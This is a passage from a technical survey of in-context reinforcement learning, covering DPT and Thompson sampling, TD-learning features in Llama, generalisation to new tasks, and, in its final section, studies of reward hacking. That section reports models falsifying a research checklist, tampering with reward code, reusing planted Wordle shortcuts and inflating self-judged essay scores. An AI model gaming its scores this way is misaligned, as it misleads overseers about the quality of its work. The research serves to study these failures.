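The claim that the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT) performs Thompson sampling follows from how its loss treats uncertainty. In the earlier bandit, option A had three successes and one failure, and option B had one failure. Among training bandits with this record, B is the better option in one out of seven. The loss is therefore lowest when the network gives B a probability of 1/7, which is also how often Thompson sampling picks B. So a perfectly trained network that samples its actions from its output probabilities is a Thompson sampler.

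Lin and colleagues generalise this argument. A network that imitates an expert learns the average of what the expert would do across all tasks consistent with the record. In Algorithm Distillation, the expert is the source algorithm, which sees the same record as the network, so the network learns that algorithm. In DPT, the expert knows the best action for each task, and averaging its choices over the possible tasks gives Thompson sampling.

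They also bound how much reward an imperfectly trained network can lose relative to this ideal. If the network is large enough to represent the ideal closely, the loss grows no faster than

T² √(R log N / n),

where T is the number of rounds, n is the number of training records, log N measures the size of the class of networks, and R measures how far the training contexts differ from those the ideal algorithm would collect. For Algorithm Distillation, R is 1. In the LinUCB construction, log N can grow as fast as T³·⁵, so the bound becomes informative only when n exceeds roughly T⁵·⁵. For 500 rounds, that is about 7 × 10¹⁴ records, even before the constants and the numbers of options and features are included. The theorem explains why more data should bring a network closer to the ideal, but it can't show that a network trained on a realistic amount of data is close.

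*Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applies similar reasoning to general language models. In its main tests, the model sees the losses of all options after each round, so it does not have to explore. But the losses can follow any sequence, including one designed to exploit the model. Regret is the model's total loss minus that of the best single option in hindsight, and under a good method it grows more slowly than the number of rounds. GPT-4's regret did so on most sequences tested.

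Their explanation assumes that the training text often contains noisy evidence about some options, followed by the truly best choice. For example, a list of how often someone clicked on three films might be followed by a survey answer naming that person's favourite. If the noise is Gaussian and the model is expressive enough, the best way to predict such text is to sum each option's losses, add random noise to the totals and choose the option with the lowest result. This algorithm, follow-the-perturbed-leader, has low regret on every sequence. As with DPT, the random choices reflect what the context leaves uncertain. The assumption about the text is hypothetical, because the companies have not published their training data.

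GPT-4 failed on a sequence that gives a loss of 10 to whichever of two options the model currently favours and 0 to the other. The two losses add up to 10 per round, so the better option's loss averages at most 5. A model that puts a probability of 0.9 on its favourite has an expected loss of 9 per round, so its regret grows by at least 4 per round on average. It can keep its regret low only by choosing almost evenly between the two options.

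Park and colleagues fitted their follow-the-perturbed-leader account to GPT-4's choices. It predicted them well where regret was low, but not where GPT-4 failed. GPT-4 also did well when the better option alternated, because it recognised the pattern. An algorithm that uses only total losses cannot recognise alternation, so GPT-4 must also have been using the order of the losses. Follow-the-perturbed-leader is therefore at best a partial description of what the model computes.

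They also propose training a model directly to minimise regret, without labels for the best action. For a single attention layer, they prove that this training can produce follow-the-regularised-leader, another established algorithm. On the sequences where GPT-4 failed, the regret of transformers trained this way grew slowly.

### Testing whether DPT is a Thompson sampler

The posterior-sampling theorem applies to a network with enough capacity and unlimited training data. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler?* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested whether real networks meet two conditions required of any posterior sampler.

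The first condition is that the action probabilities depend only on sufficient statistics. For rewards of 0 or 1, these are the number of tries and the total reward of each option, so the order of the rounds must not matter.

The second condition, the martingale property, is that beliefs do not drift predictably. In the two-option example, another try of B changes the probability of picking it from 1/7 to 2/7 after a success or 1/14 after a failure. On the evidence so far, B succeeds with probability 1/3, so the expected new probability is

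1/3 × 2/7 + 2/3 × 1/14 = 1/7,

the same as before. If an agent could predict that its belief would rise, it should already have raised it.

To test the first condition, Chen and colleagues took records from 5,000 bandits and compared the network's action probabilities before and after altering each record. One alteration sorted the rounds from lowest to highest reward, and the other replaced each option's rewards with different numbers with the same average. DPT failed every test on all three types of bandit, with p-values from 2 × 10⁻⁴ to below 10⁻³⁰⁰.

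The martingale test requires a network that can predict future rewards, which DPT cannot do, so Chen and colleagues built two variants. DPT′ predicts the best option and its reward, while GDPT predicts the next choice and reward in records of Thompson sampling. Both variants failed every test of the first condition. DPT′ also failed every martingale test, and GDPT failed 78 of 80. Yet on bandits with Gaussian rewards, GDPT's regret closely followed that of Thompson sampling. Matching an algorithm's performance is therefore not evidence that a network carries it out.

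With 5,000 pairs of records, however, even a very small deviation is statistically significant. For a bandit with five options, the average shift in the action probabilities needs to be only about 0.04 times the standard deviation of the individual shifts. Many of the p-values correspond to much larger average shifts. A p-value of 10⁻³⁰⁰ corresponds to about half a standard deviation, while DPT's weakest result, in a bandit with ten options, corresponds to about 0.08 standard deviations. But a shift that is large relative to the standard deviation can still be small in absolute terms. If the standard deviation were two percentage points, half of it would be one point, which would hardly affect regret. The test also misses shifts that cancel out across records, because it measures only averages.

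The altered records are also very different from the training data. For Gaussian and 0-or-1 rewards, DPT was trained on records of random play, in which high and low rewards are mixed. In a sorted record of 0-or-1 rewards, every 0 comes before every 1. With 25 of each, the chance of this order arising at random is about 1 in 10¹⁴. In the Gaussian bandits, the replacement rewards have a standard deviation of nearly 0.6, compared with the usual 0.3 for a single option. A true posterior sampler would handle both changes correctly, so DPT's failures show that it has not learned the exact rule, but not how far it departs from that rule on ordinary records.

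Sensitivity to order does not fully explain the failures. Chen and colleagues also trained versions of DPT and DPT′ that cannot detect the order of the rounds. These versions passed the sorting test by design but still failed with replaced rewards, and DPT′ still failed the martingale test. A more informative test would be to shuffle records of random play, which are just as typical after shuffling, and report the average size of the change in each action's probability.

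The martingale results for DPT′ have a further problem, because its training labels contain only the rewards of best options. In the two-option example, B succeeds with probability 1/3 on the evidence so far, but with probability 2/3 if it is the better option. DPT′ learns the higher figure and then treats its imagined rewards as ordinary ones. Even if DPT′ were perfectly trained and predicted each option's reward this way, its average probability of picking B would drift from 0.143 to 0.151 after one imagined round. GDPT does not have this problem, and many of its results were less extreme. Its 78 failures are therefore the better evidence, although the tests for each record length all started from a single fixed record.

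Chen and colleagues based their approach on a 2024 study by Falck and colleagues, which found that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and other language models violate the martingale property in ordinary in-context learning.

### Signs of TD learning inside a language model

In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) looked for TD errors inside Llama 3 70B. At each layer, the model represents a token as 8,192 numbers, and a single concept is usually spread over many of them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to reconstruct these numbers from a few active features, which are easier to interpret. The researchers trained a separate autoencoder for each of the 80 layers on each task, then searched for features whose activity followed the TD errors of a conventional learning algorithm.

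In the first task, the model chooses left or right to enter one of two states, then chooses again to receive a reward. The first choice earns no reward, so its value depends on what follows. Over 30 episodes, the first seven with random actions, Llama 3 70B learned to do better than chance, but the 8-billion-parameter version did not. Q-learning, a TD method, described the larger model's choices better than a rule that considers only immediate rewards. The best-matching feature, in layer 34, had a correlation of 0.58 with the TD error, so it accounted for about a third of the variation. The feature's activation also jumped when the experimenters changed the rewards or transitions without warning.

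In the second task, Llama read the moves of Q-learning agents on a 5 × 5 grid and predicted their next moves. It predicted the same moves better when the record showed the true rewards than when it showed random ones. In the third task, which had no rewards, Llama read a random walk through a network of 15 named points. TD learning can estimate which points tend to follow a given point over many steps. One feature had a correlation of 0.60 with the TD error, while the highest correlation for simple surprise at the next point was 0.18.

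Correlations like these could arise without having any effect on the model's behaviour, so Demircan and colleagues also intervened:

- In the two-choice task, switching off the feature in layer 34 lowered the model's rewards and made its choices less like Q-learning. Forcing the feature to a strongly negative value weakened the traces of values and TD errors in later layers.
- In the grid task, switching off four features that closely followed the TD error made the predictions significantly worse. Switching off four unrelated features had little effect.
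- In the random walk, switching off one feature reduced the accuracy of the predictions from 24.3% to 18.9%. Guessing would give about 7%.

This is stronger evidence than the reward-sensitive attention heads in Qwen3-32B because it shows that changing the signal changes what the model does. But it does not show that Llama uses the signal to update a stored value, as TD learning would. A feature that marks an outcome as better than expected could also help the model find a successful episode to repeat. Demircan and colleagues acknowledge that they have not traced the circuit that produces the signal or updates the values.

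The control features also provide a fairly weak comparison. The researchers chose the features least correlated with the TD error. These may be mostly inactive, in which case switching them off would change little. A stricter control would be an equally active feature that tracks something else, such as the latest reward. In the random walk, features that tracked the TD error soon reappeared in later layers after the intervention, so the signal does not depend on a single feature. Because each autoencoder was specific to one task, the experiments do not show whether Llama uses the same features across tasks.

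## How far does the learning carry over to new tasks?

Liang and Lai's network carried out an exact update rule, so it worked on a cliff grid unlike any of its training tasks. Nobody knows exactly what most trained networks compute, so researchers test them on tasks left out of training. The results depend heavily on how much those tasks differ from the training tasks.

Grigsby and colleagues call two levels of the same video game "variants" and two different games "tasks". The distinction is arbitrary in theory, because two levels are different MDPs just as two games are, but it matters a great deal in practice. A new level keeps the game's controls and aim, while a new game may change both. Most tests of in-context reinforcement learning use variants. Moeini and colleagues warn that results are hard to compare across benchmarks, because each benchmark changes something different.

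### New goals in a familiar room

Dark Room makes the smallest change, since the room and the moves stay the same and only the hidden goal moves. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data* (2026) uses the 10 × 10 version, with 80 of the 100 possible goals for training and 20 for testing. It takes this split from Lee and colleagues, whose Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT) earned 61.5 per episode on the unseen goals from a record of random play. On Key-to-Door, AMAGO adapted to a new task in only 300 steps.

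The test goals lie among the training goals. A square that is not against a wall has four neighbours, and if the 20 test goals were chosen at random, the probability that all four are also test goals is about one in a thousand. The network was therefore almost always trained to reach a square next to the new goal. It can find the way by interpolating between routes it learned in training, but it still has to use the exact position of the reward, because an agent that stops one square away gets no reward.

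### Payoffs that reverse

Laskin and colleagues designed a bandit in which habits from training would be harmful. It has ten options and lasts 100 rounds. In training, the reward was more likely to be under an odd-numbered option 95% of the time. In testing, it was more likely to be under an even-numbered option 95% of the time. The training records came from UCB, and the score of each method was

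(reward − reward of random play) / (reward of UCB − reward of random play),

so random play scores 0 and UCB scores 1.

On the reversed bandits, Algorithm Distillation did nearly as well as UCB. RL² learned bandits like those in training but not the reversed ones, and the control trained only on expert play did poorly on both. Moeini and colleagues regard Algorithm Distillation's result as the first remarkable case of out-of-distribution generalisation in the field.

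The test is less demanding than it sounds. The rules of the task stay the same, and if the 95% refers to the share of training tasks, one in 20 of those tasks already favoured an even option, so the test only makes a rare kind of task common. UCB also ignores the options' numbers and begins by trying every option, so even the records from "odd" tasks include trials of the even ones. The reversal would not affect a network that copies UCB faithfully. The result is good evidence that the network copied UCB's way of choosing and not just the choices it usually ended up with.

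Favouring odd options earned RL² more reward in training, but an ideal learner with the same training would have recovered when the good option was even. RL² had learned something cruder. If one option gives a reward with probability 0.8 and the other nine with probability 0.2, the ideal learner starts by treating each odd option as 19 times as likely to be the good one as each even option. Each failure of an odd option divides that ratio by 4, and each success multiplies it by 4. After three more failures than successes, the ratio is about 0.3 (19/4³), so the odd option is less likely to be the good one than an untried even option. Ruling out all five odd options takes about 25 rounds on average, which leaves most of the run for finding the good even option.

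Researchers disagree about how to classify such results. In *Generalization to New Sequential Decision Making Tasks with In-Context Learning*, Raparthy, Hambro and colleagues (2023) list Laskin and colleagues' work as generalisation within the training distribution, because only the rewards change.

### New physics and new target speeds

MuJoCo is a physics simulator in which a network controls simple robots, such as the four-legged Ant and the two-legged HalfCheetah. Experimenters can change the friction or the mass of a robot's parts, or set a different target speed or direction for its running.

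The best documented score comes from *Vintix II* (Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues, 2026), which used the DPT method to train one large network on ten collections of simulated tasks. On unseen MuJoCo variations, the network scored 1.00, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is the performance of the expert policy that supplied the training labels.

That score shows that the network can handle the variations, but not that it learned to do so from its context. On the MuJoCo tasks it had trained on, it was already close to the expert's level in the first episode, when it had little experience to learn from. A gait that works on one surface may also work on a slightly more slippery one. To measure how much learning contributed, the experimenters would have to run the same network with its context erased at regular intervals and compare the scores.

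### New levels and new games

Procgen is a collection of 16 simple video games, such as platformers and puzzles, which the player sees as images. Experimenters can generate as many levels of each game as they want. Grigsby and colleagues trained a single network with 24 million parameters on all 16 games, with a context of 768 frames, and gave it two attempts at each new level. The network did better on the second attempt, especially in the six games that have a "memory" mode. In that mode the player cannot see everything it needs at once, so the first attempt supplied information that was not on the screen.

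Raparthy and colleagues trained the network on 12 Procgen games and tested it on the other four, which it had never played. In Bigfish, a training game, the player is a fish that grows by eating smaller fish, while in Ninja, a test game, the player jumps between ledges and avoids bombs. The games share the same set of possible actions, but their images, rules and rewards all differ.

The network received between one and seven expert demonstrations of the level it was about to attempt, so it did not have to discover how to play. Its scores rose with the number of demonstrations. On MiniHack, Raparthy and colleagues trained two networks on a task about crossing a series of rooms and tested them on a labyrinth, each with one demonstration in its context. The network trained on sequences of several trajectories scored 0.780, while the one trained on single trajectories scored −0.323. Each of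 the higher-scoring network's training sequences included another trajectory from the same level, so looking back at earlier trajectories helped it predict the next action.

When a demonstration comes from the right level, the network might also succeed by copying it. In a game with no randomness, it could just repeat the expert's actions. Raparthy and colleagues therefore made the Procgen games repeat the player's previous action 20% of the time, which soon takes the network off the expert's path. They also compared the network with a program that plays the expert's action whenever the current state exactly matches one in the demonstrations. The network beat this program on the new MiniHack tasks. On one Procgen game, Plunder, it did only about as well, so its score there isn't evidence that it did more than copy.

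They then measured how often the network repeated the expert's action in states that appeared in the demonstration, and compared this with its score. Eight unseen MiniHack tasks gave four different results:

- In the labyrinth and one memory task, it followed the demonstration closely and scored well.
- In two large mazes, it scored well but often departed from the demonstration. It had trained on a smaller maze of the same type and was apparently relying on that.
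- In a river crossing and a harder memory task, it followed the demonstration closely but scored badly, because small mistakes put it in states from which it could not recover.
- In a lava crossing and a game of hide-and-seek, it neither followed the demonstration nor scored well.

These experiments show that a network can imitate an expert in a game it has never seen, but they do not test whether it can learn to play one from its own rewards. Moeini and colleagues report that unseen Procgen games are particularly difficult without expert demonstrations.

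### New kinds of robot task

Meta-World is a set of 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as opening a drawer or turning a tap. One version of the benchmark, ML1, changes only the position of the object or the goal within a single task. Another, ML45, trains a network on 45 tasks and tests it on the other five. Polubarov and colleagues report results for both kinds of change with the same network:

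| Test in Meta-World | Context at the start | Score |
|---|---|---|
| New goal positions in the 45 training tasks | Empty | 0.85 |
| Five new tasks | Empty | 0.14 |
| Five new tasks | 25 expert demonstrations | 0.69 |

With an empty context, the network has to learn from its own attempts. It learned well this way when only the goal moved, but on the new tasks it achieved 14% of the expert's advantage over random play. With demonstrations, the same network did almost five times as well on these tasks, so it was capable of many of the movements they required. But it lacked a way to find out for itself which movements to make. Polubarov and colleagues also conclude that such models are good at exploiting what is in their context but still explore poorly.

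The scores for the five new tasks are rough because Polubarov and colleagues use an interquartile mean, which discards the best and worst quarter of the results. Each task makes up a fifth of the results, so the 0.14 could exclude a task that the network solved completely, and the 0.69 could exclude one that it failed completely.

Poor results on ML45 may reflect the benchmark more than the method. Grigsby and colleagues argue that 45 tasks are too few for a network to learn how to learn a new one. The tasks are also easy to tell apart, since one look at the table shows whether it holds a door or an object that needs lifting. Training therefore mostly rewards the network for knowing 45 skills and choosing among them.

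All of these robots are simulated. Moeini and colleagues wrote in February 2025 that researchers had demonstrated in-context reinforcement learning only in simulation, and 14 months later *Vintix II* still used only simulators. On a physical robot, the model would also have to handle the usual differences between simulation and the real world, and each failed attempt would take real time and might damage something.

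### Recognising a task or learning it

The gap between new goals and new tasks in Meta-World fits a hypothesis that Moeini and colleagues describe about early systems such as RL². Under this hypothesis, the network uses its record to identify the training task most similar to the current one, then acts as if it were in that task. Its performance would still improve with experience, because a longer record makes the match more reliable. In-context improvement alone therefore cannot show that a network has learned anything new.

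Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2023), in *Towards General-Purpose In-Context Learning Agents*, distinguish three stages. A network that has memorised its tasks does not improve with experience. One that identifies tasks improves, but only on tasks like those in training, while a general learner also improves on unfamiliar tasks. In an earlier image-classification experiment, they had seen networks pass through these stages as the number of training tasks rose from one to about 17 million. They tested whether a network trained on handwritten digits could also learn to classify pictures of clothing from the examples in its context.

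In the Bayesian terms used earlier for ICRL, a pure recogniser's prior gives every task outside its training set a probability of zero. No evidence can raise a probability of zero, so the recogniser can never infer that it is in a new task. A general learner's prior also covers tasks outside its training set. Real networks probably lie between the two, with a prior that extends some way beyond the training tasks.

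Some evidence that looks like learning could also come from a network recognising a familiar task. Polubarov and colleagues gave their network between 0 and 500 steps of expert play and repeatedly sampled its next action. The actions varied widely at first and converged as the context grew, which they present as consistent with posterior sampling. But a network that only recognises familiar tasks would also converge once it had found a match. Reliance on a familiar task is clearer in the two large mazes that Raparthy and colleagues tested, where the network succeeded while largely ignoring the demonstration.

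A better test needs a task whose solution is wrong for every training task. In Dark Room, an experimenter could train a network only on goals in the left half of the room, then place the goal in the right half. If the agent happens to reach the goal, a general learner will return to the square that gave the reward in the next episode, while a recogniser will still head for some square on the left. Moving the goal further from the dividing line would show how far the network can generalise. An even stricter test would swap the controls, so that "left" moves the agent to the right. A general learner would learn the new controls from its record, while a network that had stored the old ones in its weights would keep moving the wrong way.

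### Scrambling the inputs

Kirsch and colleagues built a similar kind of scrambling into training. They first trained ordinary agents with PPO and saved the play of successively better policies, skipping some so that the record improved faster. They then turned each recorded task into many by multiplying every observation s and action a by random matrices:

s′ = Ss, a′ = Aa.

If a robot's position and speed are 2 and 5, for example, one matrix might turn them into 5 and −3, and another into a different pair. S and A stay the same within a task but differ between tasks. Because the first number is not always a position and a positive action does not always mean "forward", the network has to infer from the record what its inputs mean and what its outputs do. A robot with an entirely different body is then less of a departure from the training tasks, which all had unfamiliar sensors and controls.

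After training on Ant alone, the network could solve Cartpole, in which a cart must balance a pole. It also adapted to HalfCheetah and to Reacher, a simple two-jointed arm. This is a larger change than any of the variations within MuJoCo, and recognising the nearest Ant task would help little with balancing a pole. But Kirsch and colleagues described these transfer results as early. Scrambling also adds only limited variety, because it changes how a task looks to the network but not what the task requires, so every scrambled Ant task still requires making an ant move.

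Scrambling also works with reinforcement pretraining. *Structured State Space Models for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2023) applied scrambling to a version of Cartpole that hides the speeds, with 16 attempts at each scrambled task. The network improved from one attempt to the next and kept improving beyond the number of attempts used in training.

### Training on random worlds

A more radical approach is to generate the rules at random. *OmniRL* (2025) describes a network trained on a very large number of such worlds. AnyMDP, a task generator from the same line of work, draws the transitions and rewards of each MDP at random. With 16 states, four actions and one fixed next state for each combination, there are 16⁶⁴ possible sets of transitions, or about 10⁷⁷. With so many possible worlds, a network will almost never meet the same one twice, so it can't rely on recognizing them and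 only a way of learning is worth storing in its weights.

After training, OmniRL's network learned several new tasks from Gymnasium, a standard collection of test environments. These included the grid games Cliff and Lake, a swinging pendulum and some multi-agent games. Cliff and Lake are small grids, so a random generator of MDPs could produce them, though it would be unlikely to. The pendulum, which moves continuously, is less like the training worlds.

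Training on a wider range of tasks can also slow learning on familiar ones. OmniRL found that networks focused on identifying tasks needed fewer steps on familiar tasks but often failed to generalise, and that the number of training tasks determined the balance between speed and generalisation. The Bayesian account predicts this trade-off, because a learner that considers only 80 possible goals can settle on the right one sooner than a learner that considers every possible set of rules. Which learner is better depends on whether the tasks it will face are already known.

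Adding more levels of the same game does not make up for a lack of variety in training. When Raparthy and colleagues trained on more levels of a single MiniHack task, performance on a different task improved up to about 30,000 levels and then stopped improving. Adding training tasks helped up to about eight tasks. The researchers suspect the extra data was not diverse enough.

### Larger collections of recorded tasks

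*XLand-100B* (2024) is a larger dataset for in-context reinforcement learning, with about 100 billion recorded steps. It comes from XLand-MiniGrid, a family of grid worlds that can produce millions of tasks, with rules and goals inspired by those of AdA's 3D world. Its tasks vary more than Dark Room's, but they all take place on a grid.

The Vintix models are trained on data from different kinds of simulation. The first, described in *Vintix* (2025), used Algorithm Distillation. The paper illustrates the model's performance on new tasks with one successful and one failed attempt each from Meta-World and Bi-DexHands, where two simulated hands handle objects. The model's successor was trained on 3.2 times as much data: 710 million steps from 209 tasks in ten collections, which include robot control, driving, and heating and cooling buildings. Polubarov and colleagues kept another 46 tasks for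 testing.

They also replaced Algorithm Distillation with DPT, which required a change because DPT was designed for choosing among a few separate actions. A robot's actions are continuous, and averaging two good ones can produce a bad one. If an arm can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, the average of the two movements hits it. Their network therefore learns to turn random noise into an action. In training, it sees a mixture of a random vector x₀ and the expert's action a*,

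xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + ta*,

for t between 0 and 1, and learns to predict the direction from one to the other, a* − x₀. In use, it starts from new noise and follows its predicted directions in small steps until t reaches 1. Some starting points lead to the left and others to the right, so the network can represent both options without mixing them.

With expert demonstrations, the network scored 1.02 on unseen driving tasks, 1.00 and 0.92 on two collections of control problems, and 0.78 on managing energy in buildings. It did about as well without demonstrations in eight of the ten collections, including these four; the exceptions were Meta-World and Bi-DexHands. The eight results would be impressive if the network had learned the tasks from its own rewards, but it could have done just as well if the tasks needed little learning. Among these eight, for instance, the MuJoCo tests only vary the parameters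 of known tasks.

Two features of the design limit how far the network can generalise. It has separate input and output layers for each group of tasks with the same sensors and controls, so it needs new layers before it can attempt a task with a new kind of body. The dataset is also small for the network's size, with less than one recorded step for each of its 928 million parameters. Polubarov and colleagues compare this with the roughly 20 tokens per parameter recommended for language models. More data might improve the score of 0.14 on new Meta-World tasks, but nobody has shown this yet.

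### Transfer without learned weights

In May 2026, He and colleagues studied which tasks their hand-built network for TD learning could handle, rather than training on more tasks. Training adjusted only the size of each layer's update, so the network cannot have memorised the tasks in its attention weights. Any transfer must therefore come from the algorithm.

One study used five Meta-World tasks and created policies of different quality by adding different amounts of noise to an expert's actions. Among four of the tasks, a network tuned on one also reduced its TD error on others: picking up and placing an object, doing the same around a wall, placing an object on a shelf, and sliding a plate. It failed on the fifth task, pressing a button.

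The network fails at button-pressing because the task needs a very different value of a constant, δ, from the one that works for the four successful tasks, and the network cannot change δ in response to its context. This constant controls how strongly the network favors similar states. A recorded state x influences the estimate for another state y in proportion to exp(x·y/δ). Suppose x·y is 1 for one recorded state and 0.5 for another. With δ = 1, the first has 1.6 times as much influence as the second. With δ = 0.1, it has 148 times as much, so the network relies almost entirely on the closest match.

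This result explains why one set of weights can work on several tasks and when it will fail. It is a long way from general learning on a robot, because the network does not choose actions. He and colleagues also restricted the estimates to the early part of each episode, because the values jump too abruptly later. A small TD error means that the estimates agree with one another and with the observed rewards from step to step, but this does not guarantee that the robot would act well on them.

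### Unfamiliar games for language models

ARC-AGI-3 is a broader test of current language models. It consists of short games invented for the test, with no instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, people could solve all of the games and the best models scored under 1%. By November, according to results collected by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% and GPT-6.2 Astra 70.3% on the standard setup. ARC Prize verified a score of 100% for Astra on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models.

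After each action, the player sees the new state of a grid of coloured cells. It also finds out when it has completed a level or lost the game, but it gets no numerical reward for individual moves. The benchmark's score takes into account how many actions the player needs compared with people, so 79% is not simply the share of games that Claude solved.

These scores show that language models can now learn to play unfamiliar games from their own actions, without expert demonstrations. The specialised networks could not learn new Meta-World tasks this way, but the comparison is rough because a language model starts with far more knowledge than a network trained only on robot data.

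The scores do not measure how much the models learn from reward, because most of the information in these games comes from watching what each action does. A player who presses a key and sees a block move has learned a rule, whether or not the move earned anything. The player may also guess the aim from the screen, since a gap with the same shape as a movable block is a strong hint. Completing a level is the one clear reward, and it comes late and rarely. It probably helps mainly by confirming the aim, which is useful on the next level of the same game. An experimenter could measure the effect of this reward by giving a model recordings of its own play on earlier levels, with and without the signal that marks success, and comparing how quickly it solves the next level.

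The scores also do not show whether the models recognise or learn. The rise from under 1% came with new models, whose weights differ from those tested in March. Their training may have made them better at exploring any game, or it may have included many similar games. For Astra, a change of setup alone raised the score by almost 30 points, so part of what looks like a model's ability to learn a new game depends on the software that runs the model.

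## What goes wrong when the reward is flawed or corrupted?

A reward usually stands in for something harder to measure. A test suite checks only some of a program's requirements, and a model that grades essays applies its rubric imperfectly. A system that learns from such a score gets better at the task only to the extent that higher scores reflect better work. When a system gets a high score without doing the intended work, researchers call it reward hacking or specification gaming.

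*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) points out that a score that is always too high by the same amount still ranks every attempt correctly, so not every scoring error is dangerous. An error becomes dangerous when it makes a bad attempt outscore a good one and the system can find that bad attempt. Suppose honest work correctly scores 0.6, while a worthless shortcut that deserves 0 scores 0.9. A system that starts using the shortcut half the time raises its average score from 0.6 to 0.75, while the true average quality of its work falls from 0.6 to 0.3.

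This can happen without any change to the weights. In a production system Wahi describes, a revised prompt raised the pass rate for a model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the model identified defects no more precisely than before. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports a self-improving loop that scored 47 out of 47 on a contract-analysis test, while the same instructions scored 68.1% in a cleaned environment without tools.

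### Finding a shortcut by trial and reflection

*Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid, Sträter et al., 2024) tested whether models would discover such shortcuts from experience in their context. In the main task, a model could earn a high reward only by altering a checklist so that unfinished research looked finished. After each attempt, the model saw its reward. If the reward was below a threshold, the researchers prompted it to reflect on how to do better and try again, with all its earlier attempts and reflections still in context.

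GPT-4o mini gamed the task in 2% of these runs, but never in 10,000 single attempts. Three other models, GPT-4o, o1-mini and o1-preview, reached rates of up to 97%. Repetition alone doesn't explain GPT-4o mini's result, even though these rates are cumulative and extra attempts can only raise them. With no successes in 10,000 attempts, its true rate per attempt is unlikely to be above about 0.03%, and at that rate 50 independent attempts would include at least one success only 1.5% of the time.

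Because honest work could not succeed in this experiment, it shows that models can find a shortcut, but not that they prefer one. Not every case was deliberate deception, since in some the model tried to complete the remaining research even though the prompt said it was too late. Reflection alone never led a model to tamper with the code that calculated its reward. Tampering occurred only after McKee-Reid and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on high-scoring attempts from runs that used reflection, and even then it was very rare.

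Newer models show a similar pattern. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, planted shortcuts in text games so that a program could detect their use. In one test, models played ten games of Wordle in a row with the full record in context. GPT-5 Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often needed several games to find the hidden solution, but once a model had used it, the model almost always used it again. Qwen3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5 never used it in this test. In single games, explicitly forbidding the use of shortcuts reduced it but did not eliminate it.

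Some of this gaming probably comes from training rather than from the context. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared four pairs of open models and found that reinforcement learning for reasoning raised the rate of gaming by 32% to 170%. A gaming rate that rises over successive attempts is therefore better evidence of in-context learning than a high rate alone.

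### Scores that rise while quality falls

A judge can also become less reliable as the conversation grows. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had one model act as both author and judge of college application essays. In each of five rounds, the judge gave written advice and a score from 1 to 10, and the author revised the essay. The study tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 separately, using 23 original essays. Three people scored each version by the same rubric, and nobody scored two versions from the same series of revisions.

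With GPT-3.5, the judge's essay scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. Both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. With GPT-4, the gap was smaller, and the human scores rose for later essays.

Pan and colleagues suggest that author and judge share blind spots, so the revisions drift towards writing that both overrate. But a second GPT-3.5 judge, which saw each essay without the earlier conversation, gave scores close to the human ones. If shared blind spots were the whole explanation, this judge should have overrated the essays too. The conversation must have contributed to the inflation, perhaps because the first judge could see the author following its advice. Consistent with this, the gap between the first judge's scores and the human ones became statistically insignificant when author and judge saw different amounts of the history.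 Scoring each version in a fresh context is therefore an easy precaution.

A score can also be accurate but incomplete. In *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*, by Alexander Pan and others, a model repeatedly revised tweets to increase engagement. The tweets also became more toxic, which the engagement score did not measure.

Nobody appears to have repeated the essay study on newer models. The closest recent result, in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), comes from training that updates the weights. Training a model on its own verdicts raised those verdicts by 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, with no gain in accuracy. Training on correct answers raised accuracy by 0.03 and left the gap between verdicts and accuracy almost unchanged.

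### Does a weak response to reward make models safer?

Kwon, Koh and colleagues found that false rewards in the prompt worked nearly as well as true ones, which suggests that the models hardly responded to their scores. This is compatible with McKee-Reid and colleagues' finding that a model can game its score, because the two experiments asked different things of the models. Kwon, Koh and colleagues mostly showed models bare scores and allowed no reasoning before the next attempt. McKee-Reid and colleagues told the model that it had fallen short and asked it to work out why. To change its approach, that model needed to know only that its last attempt had failed, not how a score of 0.7 differs from one of 0.4.

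A system can also game a score through selection, even if the model doesn't respond to rewards. If a model randomly takes a shortcut in 1% of attempts, 50 attempts will include at least one shortcut about 40% of the time. A system that keeps the highest-scoring attempt, or stops at the first success, will then pick the shortcut.

A model that imitates its past attempts may also repeat a shortcut once it is in the record, whatever the reward. This could explain why the shortcut recurred in the Wordle games, where the record also showed the model where to find the answer. If the model responds only weakly to reward, a low score after a gamed attempt would do little to correct the habit.

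It should still offer some protection against gradual gaming, in which a model has to notice small differences in score and follow them. Experimenters could measure how much the reward contributes by repeating the checklist test with the rewards hidden or shuffled, while still asking for the same reflections at the same points. McKee-Reid and colleagues did not run this control.

### When the feedback is wrong

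False feedback does more harm when it tells the model what to change. In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave six models 184 programming problems and swapped the expected outputs of two tests per problem, leaving the other tests correct. After each attempt, the model saw one test its program had failed. It had eight further turns to revise the program. Hidden, correct tests measured whether the program actually worked.

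The share of correct programs fell over the turns for all six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 often broke a program to satisfy a false test and repaired it when a correct test appeared. Claude's errors accumulated, although it had improved steadily when all the tests were correct. A false test gives the model a specific reason to change its old program, which it could still copy after a false score.

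Reinforcement learning on accurate feedback made Qwen3 8B more likely to follow false feedback. The number of turns in which it changed its program to fit an incorrect test rose from 229 to 855. Adding examples with incorrect tests to the training data cut the number to 85, and the model then improved over the turns despite the incorrect tests. But it did slightly worse on a separate set of problems with correct tests, apparently because it had become less likely to accept feedback.

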